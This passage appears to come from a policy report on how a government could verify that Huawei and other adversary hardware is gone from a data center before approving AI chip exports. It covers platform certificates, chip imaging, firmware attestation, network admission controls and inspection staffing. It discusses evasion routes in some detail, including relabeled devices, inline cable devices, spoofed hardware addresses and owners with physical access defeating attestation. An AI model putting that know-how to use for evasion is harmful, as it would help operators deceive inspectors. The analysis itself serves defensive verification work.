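Resellers often add memory or drives before delivery. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, recommends that buyers require resellers to document these changes in a supplementary "delta" certificate. It also advises buyers to treat any machine that fails the check as defective and return it.

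### The NIST demonstration

Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) showed how an organization could put these checks into practice. Their guide, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (SP 1800-34), comes from the US standards institute NIST. They used laptops from several brands, three servers from Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Intel, and three Seagate hard drives.

Under the guide, the administrator of a newly delivered machine first obtains its certificate from the machine or a website. Software checks who signed the certificate and whether anyone has altered it. The software then scans the machine and compares the results with the certificate. Finally, the administrator adds the machine to the organization's inventory under a unique identifier. If staff later change a part, they create a new baseline.

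The team also tested whether the tools would detect a swapped part. They gave Intel's software the parts file for a different machine, and then the wrong certificate, and it rejected both. In another test, they changed the simulated hardware of a virtual machine, and the monitoring system detected the change. These results are encouraging, but the tests were fairly easy. The guide does not describe anyone replacing a server part with a forgery designed to pass the scan.

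Diamond and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try to break the system as a skilled attacker would, and that some of the software was only a proof of concept. They also excluded any protection that a customer can't check electronically. They did not test AI chips, network switches or cameras.

The method has three further weaknesses for finding adversary hardware:

- **A valid certificate doesn't mean that the parts are acceptable.** If the factory installed a YMTC drive and recorded it correctly, the server will pass. The inspector still has to compare the parts list with the list of banned companies.
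- **The scan finds only parts that identify themselves to software.** Intel's tool could read the main board, processors, memory, drives and power supplies, among other things. A small power-control chip on the board usually has no way to report who made it.
- **Many parts can lie about their identity.** A memory module typically reports a name and serial number stored on it, which a forger could copy. The Seagate drives were much harder to imitate because each one had its own key and used it to sign a fresh challenge from the server.

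Organizations can also create their own certificates for machines already in use, which could help inspectors check that adversary hardware has not returned. Inspectors could scan a server, record its parts in a signed baseline, and repeat the scan a year later. Comparing the second scan with the baseline should show whether someone had added a network card, but it would not show where the original parts came from.

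Inspectors would have to check who signs changes to the component records. For some laptops, the owner can issue a delta certificate to record a replaced part, so a dishonest operator could approve its own Huawei card. Dell's arrangement is safer because its technicians update the server's parts list and Dell signs the new version.

### How far the records reach in 2026

The most detailed vendor records list individual chips and resistors. Lenovo offered such records for its servers through an Intel program called Transparent Supply Chain. The equipment that assembled each main board recorded every part, including its part number and where it came from. Workers scanned the barcodes of the larger components, and Intel signed the final record.

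Even this may not establish who made a chip, because Lenovo didn't say whether "where it came from" meant the chip factory or only the company that sold the chip. Buyers also had to order the records as an option, and Lenovo now marks its introduction to the program as describing a withdrawn product. Lenovo is a Chinese company, so an operator that had promised to exclude all Chinese vendors couldn't use its servers even with good records.

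Ordinary platform certificates are much easier to get but contain less detail. The NSA found in 2023 that most makers of servers, laptops and desktops offered them as standard or as an option. Dell provides signed factory records for its PowerEdge servers. Dell's *Secured Component Verification* lists the certificates for business PCs as a paid option at purchase. HPE's *Do you want to defend applications and data before your server is* advertises the company's Trusted Supply Chain service for selected servers, now including the ProLiant Gen12 line.

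Supermicro, whose servers featured in the replica case, sells a similar check. According to the company's *System Attestation*, the check compares a server's hardware and firmware with their state when the server shipped, but it covers 13th-generation systems and requires a separate license.

These checks are quick enough to use on every server. In marketing material, Dell says its tool is up to 95 percent faster than HPE's and can check many servers at once, even before they have an operating system. But an operator can run the check only if it ordered the right option and the factory created a record, so the check would not help with a server from 2019 that arrived without a certificate.

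Vendors are still extending these programs. Intel (2025) announced another, Assured Supply Chain, but started with selected processors for business PCs rather than servers. Slides from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the certificate standard, describe a planned version that would connect the hardware list to the machine's firmware (*Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology*, 2024).

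The NSA guide and the vendors' programs are mainly for computers, which leaves a bigger gap for the switches, cameras, batteries and cooling controls that an operator removing Huawei equipment also has to replace. For these, a buyer may get only the supplier's word, or evidence that the supplier has good procedures. *Securing Converged Data Center Infrastructure Through Supply Chain Trust*, from the telecom industry association TIA, promotes SCS 9001, a standard that covers a company's procedures for sourcing, building and tracking its products. A tender for modular data centers in Paraguay requires SCS 9001 registration for critical components. But TIA says the standard does not certify individual products, so registration would not show that a particular switch contains no Huawei chip.

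Large buyers can demand more in their contracts. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies facing the strongest state hackers keep lists of approved manufacturers and extend their requirements to their suppliers' suppliers. It also calls for physical inspection and tests for counterfeit parts. The standard is an early draft, but a customer buying 35,000 AI chips would have enough bargaining power to ask for much of this.

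### Examining boards and chips

Laboratories can check some of the information in the records. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) surveys the main methods, which include microscopy, X-rays and electrical tests.

A technician with an ordinary microscope can read chip markings and look for signs that someone has sanded them off or resoldered a part. X-rays show the silicon and wiring inside a closed package, and a CT scan can reveal a chip hidden between the layers of a circuit board. These images are most useful when the laboratory has a trusted example to compare them with. They generally don't show which factory made a chip.

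A laboratory may have to open a chip's package and examine the silicon under an electron microscope to find out which company manufactured the chip. In 2023 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a new Huawei phone and concluded that SMIC had made its main processor. The same kind of analysis could identify a SMIC chip in a server, but it normally destroys the chip.

Much of the recent research addresses the harder problem of finding a malicious change inside an otherwise genuine chip. In a 2023 experiment, Puschner and colleagues compared microscope images of four chips with design files in which they had planted 40 differences. They found 37 and wrongly flagged about 500 of roughly 1.5 million circuit cells.

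*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) presents an improved method that found every planted difference in that experiment. The method also produced many more false alarms on the chip with 65-nanometer features, because the software often misidentified bright spots in the images as connections between layers. According to the paper, an attacker who chose the right circuit cells to replace would have a high chance of escaping any kind of optical inspection.

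The researchers got those results with the help of the chips' design files. An inspector in Abu Dhabi would rarely have such files for the chips in a server. But a removal claim usually depends only on who made the chip, not on whether it has hidden circuits.

Electrical tests leave the chip intact. One such test measures how a device draws power while it runs and compares the result with known good devices. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* notes that such external tests are worse than imaging at locating the changed circuit. They may also need larger samples or more complex analysis to limit false alarms.

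If a site has 20,000 devices with 50 important chips each, a test that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of chips would produce 1,000 false alarms. At half an hour per device, a single X-ray machine running 2,000 hours a year would need five years to examine all the devices.

Laboratory tests are therefore better suited to samples. If inspectors pick 60 servers at random from a large batch and find no SMIC chips in any of them, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the servers in the batch contain one. They should test each production batch separately because manufacturers switch suppliers. To avoid destroying expensive working servers, the operator could buy extra main boards from the same batches, as long as the inspectors choose which boards go to the laboratory.

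## What can firmware attestation prove, and what does it miss?

Laboratory tests are practical only for small samples, but inspectors could check the firmware of thousands of machines in a few hours if the machines support attestation. A device that supports it can send a cryptographically signed report that proves its identity and states what firmware it is running. Inspectors can use these reports to confirm that the servers an operator bought to replace its Huawei equipment are genuine and run the firmware they should. But a device that never sends a report doesn't appear in the results, so attestation can't show that the Huawei equipment is gone.

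### How a device reports on itself

Attestation depends on a secret key that the hardware uses to sign messages but never releases. In Nvidia's H100, for example, the factory fuses keys into the chip (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The maker issues a certificate that links the key to the device's serial number, so anyone can check whether a signed message came from that device.

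The device also needs a trustworthy record of its firmware, which it makes with a hash function. This turns a file of any size into a short number, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different number. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) explains how routers and switches can record their firmware this way as they start up. The first program hashes the second, stores the result in a security chip and then starts the second. The second does the same for the third, and so on until the operating system is running.

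The security chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Software can add to this value but can't set it to a number of its choice, and only a restart clears it. If someone replaces the third program with a malicious one, the second program records the malicious program's hash before starting it, and the malicious program can't erase that record.

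To get a report, the verifier (the computer doing the checking) sends the device a random number that it has never used before. The security chip signs this number together with its stored value. The device returns the signed report, its certificate and a log of the programs it started. The random number stops a device from replaying an old report made before someone changed the firmware. The verifier then compares the hashes in the log with reference values, which the maker usually publishes for each firmware version.

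This record has two gaps. No earlier program can measure the first one that runs, so the verifier has to take it on trust. The measurements also date from the last restart, and a switch can run for a year without one. The procedure that Fedorkow and colleagues describe doesn't cover continuous checks of running software, so an attacker who breaks in after startup may leave no trace in the report.

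### A server with the wrong firmware

Suppose inspectors check a replacement server's baseboard management controller, the small computer that lets administrators control the server remotely. According to the operator's records, the controller runs version 2.14 of the maker's firmware.

1. The inspectors' laptop sends the controller a random 32-byte number.
2. The controller returns its certificate, its startup log and a signed report.
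3. The laptop confirms that the maker issued the certificate and that the serial number matches the inventory.
4. It checks the signature and confirms that the report contains the number it just sent.
5. It recalculates the combined value from the log and gets the value in the signed report, so nobody has edited the log.
6. It looks up the main firmware. The hash in the log starts with 9c41, but the maker's reference value for version 2.14 starts with 7be0.

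The report is genuine and comes from the right controller, but the controller isn't running version 2.14. The laptop then searches the maker's other reference values. If 9c41 belongs to version 2.11, staff probably missed an update. If it matches none of the maker's values, the operator may have written its own firmware, as some large operators do, or someone may have tampered with the controller.

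Inspectors should follow Kelley's advice and copy the unexpected firmware before anyone replaces it. Staff can then install version 2.14 and restart the controller, and the laptop can repeat the check with a new random number.

A hardware repair can also cause an innocent mismatch. Nvidia warns that permanently turning off faulty memory channels, a repair made to some of its Hopper-generation chips, changes the measurements. Older drivers don't recognize the change, so genuine chips can fail attestation. A government that treated every failure as cheating would accuse some honest operators.

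Attestation reports can contain more than a firmware hash. For its network cards, Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* also lists a security version number, hashes of the hardware configuration and the status of special debugging access. The security version number lets a verifier reject genuine Nvidia firmware that is old and has known flaws.

An operator may not want to give these reports to a foreign government, because a list of firmware versions can help an attacker choose a target. Inspectors could run the check on site and take away only the results.

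### The standards in use in 2026

Several standards and products handle different parts of this process:

| Name | What it is | Where it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM) | A security chip that protects keys and stores startup measurements | Servers, PCs, and some routers and switches |
| DICE | A way to derive a device's keys from a built-in secret and its firmware | Small devices without a TPM |
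| SPDM | A common set of messages for questioning components | Drives, network cards and AI chips inside a server |
| Caliptra | An open design for the security circuits inside a chip | New processors, AI chips and drives |
| Nvidia Remote Attestation Service | An online service that checks reports | Nvidia's AI chips and the NVSwitch chips that connect them |

DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) makes a device's key depend on its firmware. When the device starts, it combines its built-in secret with the hash of the first changeable program and derives a key from the result. If anyone alters that program, the device derives a different key, which doesn't match its certificate.

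The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets a server's management controller query each card and drive separately. DMTF, an industry body that writes computer management standards, released the first version in 2019 and version 1.4 in May 2025. ISO/IEC published SPDM as an international standard in February 2026, as *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

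A component can support SPDM and still come from an unacceptable company. The contributors to DMTF's *SPDM Specification* include engineers from Alibaba and Lenovo, and the standard supports Chinese cryptographic algorithms. A Huawei drive that followed the standard could return a valid report with a genuine Huawei certificate. To reject the drive, the verifier has to leave Huawei off its list of trusted makers, so whoever writes that list needs to follow the removal condition's definition of adversary hardware.

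Caliptra is a design that chipmakers can build into their own products. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. Bryankel's *Caliptra 2.1* (2025), a Microsoft blog post, puts the complete design at about 1.6 million logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is less than 0.01 percent of the 80 billion transistors in an H100. Caliptra could easily be larger than everything else on a simple power-control chip, so chipmakers will probably add it to expensive chips first.

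Nvidia's service checks a chip's report against Nvidia's reference values and returns a signed result. Nvidia launched it for the H100 in July 2023 and added the Blackwell generation in January 2025, so it should cover the GB300 chips that G42 won approval to buy. The service runs in the cloud, which makes it hard to use in a data center deliberately cut off from the internet. Some operators may also object to Nvidia collecting the chip's unique identity and the customer's IP address.

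### How many devices can answer

No one appears to have published a count of how many switches, drives, network cards or power controllers in today's data centers support attestation. Product documents show which models support it, but not how many units operators have installed or whether they use the feature.

Attestation support is clearest for recent network cards. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3, the last of which is a network card with its own processors. A site full of new Nvidia servers may therefore have good coverage of its network cards.

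Whether a storage drive supports SPDM depends partly on its type of connection. *SPDM Post-Quantum, Authorization, and Storage* (Hilland and Henning, 2025) reports that many drives that use NVMe, the usual connection for fast solid-state drives, support it. Drives with the older SAS and SATA connections had no standard way to exchange SPDM messages until May 2025. The new standard doesn't add SPDM to drives already in use, and some NVMe models also lack it. Solidigm, a large maker of data center drives, offers it starting with the D7-PS1xxx series.

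Switches are harder to assess. Fedorkow and colleagues, who work for Juniper, Cisco and the NSA, wrote their attestation procedure for commercial routers, switches and firewalls. That suggests the big American brands take attestation seriously, but the procedure works only on devices whose makers included a suitable security chip and keys. There seems to be no public evidence that many power controllers support attestation.

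Large buyers are pushing for more through the Open Compute Project, in which cloud companies and their suppliers share hardware designs. In January 2026 the project published security requirements called S.O.L.I.D. They cover servers, AI chips, switches, network cards and drives, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*, an article that promotes a testing service. The article's list does not include cameras, cooling systems or backup power.

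The requirements also include SPDM 1.5 or later, according to the article. Hilland and Henning were still inviting suggestions for version 1.5 in September 2025, so equipment installed before then is unlikely to comply, and the requirements will mostly affect future purchases.

Partial coverage can still save inspectors a lot of work. Suppose 11,000 of a site's 20,000 devices return valid reports from trusted makers. If inspectors can match each report to a particular box, they can concentrate on the other 9,000. By the approximation given earlier, they would then need about 675 checks instead of 1,500 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of 40 hidden devices. This works only if they are looking for complete devices, because any of the 11,000 boxes could still contain a Huawei component that doesn't report.

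### Devices that never answer

Attestation shows that a known device is present and started with known firmware, but not that other devices are absent. If all 5,000 servers in a hall returned perfect reports, those reports would look the same whether or not there was a Huawei switch in the next room.

The verifier can notice a missing attestation report only if it expected one. If a server on the inventory stops responding, inspectors can go and look at it. But if the operator left a Huawei storage array off the inventory, the verifier won't request a report from it, so nobody will notice that one is missing. Attestation therefore provides strong evidence that part of a declaration is correct, but almost none that the declaration is complete.

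Firmware attestation can also miss hardware inside a server. Under Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023), a server must first identify which components are present, then collect a signed report from each and decide whether to accept it. A network card's report covers only that card, not anything attached to it. A small chip that can't communicate with the server won't be on the list of components, so the server won't request a report from it.

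A TPM can sometimes reveal an added card. Many cards carry a small program that the server runs during startup, and the TPM records a hash of that program separately from the hash of the server's main firmware. If a technician adds such a card, the recorded hash changes after the next restart. A card without a startup program may leave no trace. An unfamiliar hash also doesn't by itself identify the card's maker.

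Attestation is therefore more useful for checking that a site stays clean than for showing that it was clean at the start. If inspectors have searched a hall and recorded the identity of every device that can attest, they can request new reports from those devices each month. If an operator replaces a known switch with a Huawei one, the old switch's reports will stop, but if the operator adds a Huawei switch and leaves the others in place, the reports won't change.

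### Admitting only attested devices

An operator can partly fix this by refusing network access to any device that doesn't provide an acceptable report. Such a device can still sit in a rack, but it can't exchange data over that network, which addresses much of the practical risk for a removal claim.

Ethernet networks already have a suitable mechanism, a standard called 802.1X. When someone plugs in a device, the switch blocks everything except login messages, which it passes to a server that decides whether to open the port. Most networks that use 802.1X check only the identity of the device or user, but Fedorkow and colleagues suggest that it could also carry attestation reports. Two routers could check each other's reports before exchanging traffic, which matters because the switches that control access need checking too.

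The Open Compute Project applies the same idea inside a server, which can accept a component fully, limit what it can do, exclude it or disable it. An operator could similarly put a device that fails attestation on a restricted network until staff find out why it failed. This would avoid shutting down hundreds of servers over a harmless memory repair.

Inspectors can test the rule by plugging an unapproved laptop into ports they choose at random. If 60 ports all block the laptop, inspectors can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of all ports would admit it, as with the 60 servers sampled for laboratory tests. At a site with 20,000 ports, that could still leave almost 1,000 open, so inspectors should also collect the settings of every switch, which software can do quickly.

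Even a well-run network of this kind would miss several things:

- Unplugged equipment and separate camera networks escape the rule, just as they escape a network scan.
- A device with its own mobile data connection can bypass the site's network entirely.
- A device can connect through an approved server that has a second network card. The network will see only the server.
- A simple device in the middle of a cable can let the approved device at the far end do the answering. Encrypting the link prevents it from reading the traffic but not from cutting the connection.
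- Power equipment can affect a server without sending any data over the network.

The largest gap in practice may be exceptions, the devices allowed onto the network without attestation. Cameras, cooling controls and older servers often can't attest, and the operator couldn't run the building if it locked them all out. Many networks admit such devices by hardware address, which is easy to fake. The approving government could require a list of every exception, with its location and the reason for it, and inspectors could then check each device by hand.

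The rule also needs to cover every type of network on the site. 802.1X is for Ethernet, but many AI clusters connect their servers with InfiniBand, which would need its own controls. There seems to be no published example of a data center that admits only attested devices across its whole network. Because the operator controls the switches, it could relax the rule after an inspection unless someone outside the company kept receiving the logs.

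### Trusting the maker

A valid report means the device started with the maker's firmware, which may still have flaws. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that the owner is responsible for deciding whether that firmware is right for the job. The software that checks reports can also have flaws. Nvidia's release notes for its attestation service list fixes for security vulnerabilities in three releases between January and April 2025.

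The maker's honesty matters even more. For its network products, Nvidia vouches for each device's identity and supplies the reference values for its firmware. If Nvidia shipped firmware with a hidden function and published the matching hash, every affected device would pass attestation. If a thief stole the keys Nvidia uses to sign its firmware and reference values, the thief's firmware would pass too.

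Using another company's verifier only partly removes the need to rely on Nvidia. Intel offers one that can check Nvidia chips without sending each report to Nvidia's cloud service, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia.

The US government may be comfortable relying on Nvidia, which it regulates and can prosecute. It would not rely on Huawei that way, so attestation can't clear a Huawei device of suspicion. The harder cases are suppliers that fall between the two, such as a small maker of cooling controllers that buys its firmware from a Chinese contractor. The controller's certificate would be genuine and its firmware would match the maker's reference values, but neither would show who wrote the code. Like the platform certificates described earlier, attestation can confirm that a device matches what its maker recorded, but not that the device is acceptable.

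Caliptra somewhat reduces the need for trust because the project publishes its design, code and test results, and outside firms review them. A buyer still has to trust that the chip in the server matches the published design. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design files as a problem that needs more research.

### Owners with physical access

Research published in 2025 and 2026 shows that an owner with physical access to a machine can sometimes defeat its hardware protections. The makers generally say their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude them.

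That position is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents AI chips wants protection from hackers and other tenants, and it relies on the data center's guards to keep intruders away from the machines. Fedorkow and colleagues likewise advise a device's owner to protect it physically. But when the owner claims to have removed adversary hardware, the guards work for the party being inspected.

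Ansari finds a substantial but narrowing gap between the attestation that cloud companies use today and attestation that could resist a government with physical access to the chips. Ansari argues that the realistic goal is hardware that shows signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. So data center inspectors shouldn't rely on attestation reports alone. They could seal a sample of servers on one visit and check the seals on the next. A broken seal would justify opening the server even if all its reports were perfect.

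### Machines without keys

Older machines often have no key from the factory, and a software update can't give them a trustworthy one. The procedure for routers and switches requires the maker to install two keys before shipping, one to identify the device and one to sign reports about its firmware. The certificates for both must contain the same serial number, so that a compromised device can't prove its own identity and then pass off another device's clean report as its own.

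If a device has a security chip but lacks these keys, the owner can add its own. In a removal claim, the operator would then be vouching for its own equipment. Inspectors could get around this by examining each device during the baseline inspection and watching staff install the keys. They could then recognize the device on later visits, but they would still have no assurance from the maker about its origin. A machine with no protected place to store a key would need a physical check at every visit.

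## How could a government combine these checks before approving chips?

A government could run the checks as one procedure with eight stages. There seems to be no published procedure of this kind for adversary hardware, so this one combines methods from arms control, the rip-and-replace program and research on AI chip exports.

1. Agree on the banned list. The government and the operator name the companies, brands and buildings covered, and the smallest item that counts. They write this into the export conditions, along with the inspectors' right to enter and the consequences of refusing them. This prevents a later argument about whether a Huawei battery cabinet was ever included.
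2. Freeze changes and declare a baseline inventory. From an agreed date, nobody may move, sell or relabel a covered device without logging it. The operator lists everything on site, including spares and tenants' equipment, and everything it gave away or sold in the previous three years. To encourage full disclosure, the government could promise not to punish omissions that the operator corrects within 30 days.
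3. Have outsiders test the inventory. Inspectors map the building, sample devices from their own map and compare the inventory with records from suppliers and customs. They also put seals on the covered devices. Most of the evidence that the inventory is complete comes from this stage.
4. Remove and destroy the equipment in front of witnesses. Inspectors check the seals and watch the shredding, which settles what happened to the devices on the list.
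5. Reconcile serial numbers. The auditor subtracts the destroyed devices from all those the operator ever acquired. The number left over tells inspectors how large a sample they need next.
6. Test the finished facility. Inspectors search again, check the replacement equipment and collect its first attestation reports. They should finish before the chips arrive, because opening servers later would interrupt customers' work.
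7. Release the chips in batches. This produces no evidence by itself, but it gives the operator a reason to keep letting inspectors in.
8. Keep checking for equipment that returns, using short-notice visits, cameras at the loading dock and regular attestation reports.

The checks support each other only if they rely on different sources of information. If two checks each miss 20 percent of cheating attempts and fail for unrelated reasons, together they miss 4 percent. If both start from the operator's inventory, they may miss the same 20 percent.

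A government could also get information from data center staff through interviews and whistleblower programs. Baker and colleagues consider both relatively simple to set up, but warn that a whistleblower program's success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Such a program is therefore more likely to expose a hall of servers, which dozens of people would have to help hide, than 20 switches, which two technicians could hide.

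### An invented data center

All numbers in this example are illustrative. An operator wants 14,400 AI chips, enough for 200 racks, for a site it has used for eight years. It declares 12,000 devices, 2,960 of them from Huawei.

| Stage | Result | Inspector-days | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Banned list | Complete devices from Huawei and its affiliates, plus xFusion servers | 0 | 2 weeks |
| 2. Freeze and declaration | 12,000 devices, 2,960 of them covered | 0 | 3 weeks |
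| 3. Test of the inventory | 40 more Huawei switches in an unlisted storeroom | 56 | 3 weeks |
| 4. Witnessed destruction | 3,000 devices shredded | 20 | 12 weeks, including replacement |
| 5. Reconciliation | 20 devices unexplained | 20 | During stage 4 |
| 6. Test of the finished site | Nothing found in a sample of 2,400 | 36 | 2 weeks |
| 7. Release in batches | Four batches of 3,600 chips, with a visit before each of the last three | 36 | 9 months |
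| 8. Later checks | Two short-notice visits a year | 24 a year | Ongoing |

The first batch can ship after 22 weeks and 132 inspector-days. More than half of that time goes to removing and replacing equipment, which the operator would have to do even without an inspection.

In stage 3, four inspectors spend three days mapping the building, eight days sealing the covered devices and three days checking about 1,150 of the devices that the operator listed as acceptable. If the operator misdescribed 22 or more of the devices on that list, the inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. They find the storeroom during the mapping. The operator says it forgot the room, which may be true, and adds the 40 switches to the inventory.

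Supplier and customs records show that the operator acquired 3,150 covered devices over the years. A recycler confirms that it destroyed 100 of them before the freeze, and a distributor confirms that 30 went back under warranty:

3,150 − 3,000 − 100 − 30 = 20

After the operator has installed the replacements, the site again has about 12,000 devices. If all 20 missing devices were still running in rooms on the inspectors' map, a random check of 2,400 devices would have about a 1 percent chance of missing them all. If new labels fooled the inspectors half the time, that chance would rise to 12 percent.

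Suppose officials initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the operator was still using all 20 devices. Even with the relabeling problem, a clean result should reduce that to about 3 percent. But if they worried that the operator had kept just three of the devices, the same result would only reduce the chance from 20 percent to about 15 percent. Here too, checking every switch and router would help more than taking a larger random sample.

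None of these figures covers a room the inspectors never found or a device the operator moved to a sister site before the freeze.

### When the hardware is already gone

Now suppose the same operator scrapped its Huawei equipment two years before it applied for chips, so no equipment is left to freeze, seal or watch being shredded. The recycler recorded serial numbers for 2,400 of the 3,150 devices, but its receipts for the other 750 give only the weight.

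Inspectors can still test the building almost as well as before. If all 750 were still there, a random check of 48 devices would have a 95 percent chance of finding one. But inspectors lose most of the evidence about disposal, because the search would also find nothing if the 750 were working in an affiliated company's data center.

The inspectors should therefore spend more of their time on records and interviews. They might need 40 inspector-days for the building and another 40 to check old backups and shipping files and to interview separately the people who removed the hardware. In G42's case, they could ask the Microsoft employees who watched the removal which halls they visited, and when. They should also search any affiliated sites that could have taken the equipment.

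This approach takes less work than the full procedure but supports only the narrower claim that no covered equipment is in these buildings now. The government could accept that claim and approve a smaller first batch of chips, but it shouldn't treat it as proof that the operator destroyed all of the equipment.

### Choosing the inspectors

| Inspector | Main advantage | Main problem | Suitable role |
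|---|---|---|---|
| Approving government's officials | They answer to the government that needs the evidence | Too few of them | Choose the samples and lead the most important visits |
| Chip exporter | Its engineers already visit the site | It loses the sale if the operator fails | Report anything suspicious |
| Commercial partner | It knows the site and the equipment | It profits from approval | Give evidence as a witness |
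| Host government | Police powers and customs records | It may have close ties to the operator | Arrange access and accompany inspectors |
| Accredited private auditor | It can hire enough staff | The operator may be paying it | Do most of the searching |

BIS does not have enough people to do this work alone. Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 585 funded positions at the agency in fiscal 2024 and found that it had no long-term workforce plan. BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, a summary of a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Checking the site in the example would take one officer about six months.

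BIS has also struggled to keep track of the checks it orders. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined visits to confirm that exported goods were where they should be. From fiscal 2020 to 2024, BIS selected 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong for such visits, about one in 14,600 exports. It never carried out 23 of the checks, and its managers learned this only from the auditors. The audit did not cover the UAE, but a removal condition that requires regular visits would depend on the same agency.

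Companies that want the sale to go through have the staff to check a customer but little reason to check carefully. According to Secretariat's *3rd Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance* (2025), a congressional inquiry found that some large chipmakers did not audit their distributors every year, or at all. The National (2026) reports that Microsoft and Nvidia lobbied against earlier export rules. Such lobbying is ordinary, but it is a good reason not to let either company decide whether a customer has passed.

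The Institute proposes that private firms do most of the inspecting. The chip buyer would have to hire a BIS-accredited auditor, and BIS would approve the auditor's inspection plan. The auditor would make random site visits and report suspected violations to BIS, and BIS could penalize the auditor for not carrying out the plan. Accounting firms, inspection companies such as SGS and Bureau Veritas, manufacturers and new specialist firms could all apply for accreditation. BIS could require an audit as a condition of a license, or waive the license for buyers that use an auditor.

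Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting a randomly chosen chip's diversion within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' price. BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the program and six to 14 people to run it. The staffing estimate is highly uncertain, and Avellar and Grunewald point out that no accreditation system exists yet.

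Those figures are for finding missing chips. They work out to about $3,000 an inspection, which might pay for a day or two of work at a site. The first search for adversary hardware would take far longer, although later visits could check for both missing chips and adversary hardware.

The weak point is that the operator chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors would compete on cost, and an operator with something to hide would choose one that doesn't look very hard, like the "friendly" auditor alleged in the Super Micro case. BIS could punish auditors for skipping steps, but that would not catch one that followed every step carelessly.

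BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a common fund that operators contribute to, and having its own staff repeat a few inspections. It could also bar auditors from selling other services to the operators they audit. With those changes, private auditors look like the best choice for most of the work. BIS officers should still draw the random samples and attend the final inspection, because a dishonest auditor could most easily help the operator at those steps.

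### Using only new buildings

A government could avoid much of this by allowing the chips only in buildings that never held the old equipment. G42 already has projects that might qualify. In October 2025, Cisco and G42 (2025) announced an AI cluster that would use AMD's AI chips and Cisco's computing, networking, storage and optical equipment. G42 has also described a 5-gigawatt AI campus, which would have almost 14 times the combined capacity reported for Khazna's 24 existing centers.

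In a new building, inspectors don't need to take a baseline of old equipment, witness its destruction or review years of purchase records. In the invented example, that would save 96 of the 132 inspector-days. They would use some of those days to check deliveries as the building fills up, which is easier than searching a working site because they can read the labels before anyone installs the equipment.

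But a new building can still have several of the old problems:

- Its network may connect to the operator's older halls, or the same staff may manage both from one control room. A Huawei router in the old hall could then carry the new hall's traffic.
- The operator may copy customers' data and AI models to its other sites, where nobody has checked the equipment.
- Contractors may install Huawei batteries, inverters or cameras during construction, and technicians may later bring spare parts from an old site.
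- Servers from an approved brand may contain chips from a banned company.

A government could deal with the first three by requiring a list of every link to another site, banning transfers of equipment from the older halls, and checking the power and security systems as well as the racks. If the operator refuses to separate the networks, the older halls should go through the full procedure too.

This is usually the better choice for an operator that is already building. It is less attractive if the operator would have to start a new building just to meet the condition, because construction would probably take much longer than 22 weeks. It would also do little to satisfy a government that objects to the operator's whole relationship with Huawei.

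### Objections to the procedure

A host country may see American inspectors in its data centers as a violation of its sovereignty. The United States can refuse to sell the chips, so it can make inspections a condition of the sale, but the host government still has to let the inspectors in. Joint teams and a fixed list of buildings would make the inspections easier to accept. G42 has shown some willingness to cooperate, since its planned chip monitoring system would include channels for working with regulators.

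A state agency's space is harder to inspect. If a ministry has a secure hall in the same building, its government may refuse entry even if the operator would allow it. The two governments could leave that hall out of the claim, but they would then need to confirm that no network connects it to the AI chips. The written result should also state that nobody inspected the hall.

Customers may worry that inspections will expose their secrets, but inspectors need labels, serial numbers and network maps, not customers' files. The operator can give customers notice and let them attend when inspectors open their cages. Network maps would still be useful to a spy, so inspectors should store them on site under seal where possible.

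The direct cost of inspection is small compared with the price of the chips. Grunewald's figures work out to about $50,000 a chip, or $720 million for the 14,400 in the example. At an assumed $2,000 a day, the 132 inspector-days would cost $264,000, less than 0.04 percent of the chips' price. Delay is a more serious objection, because an operator that has promised computing power to customers could lose far more than the inspectors' fees by waiting five months. The operator can avoid some of the delay by starting the procedure when it orders the chips rather than when they are ready to ship.

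Perhaps the best objection is that old Huawei equipment is the wrong thing to worry about, because a Chinese company can rent AI chips over the internet without a Huawei switch in the building. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' fears that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing. Grunewald cites an estimate that smugglers probably brought more than 100,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has called some of the commentary on the July 2026 rule inaccurate and argued that the rule will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

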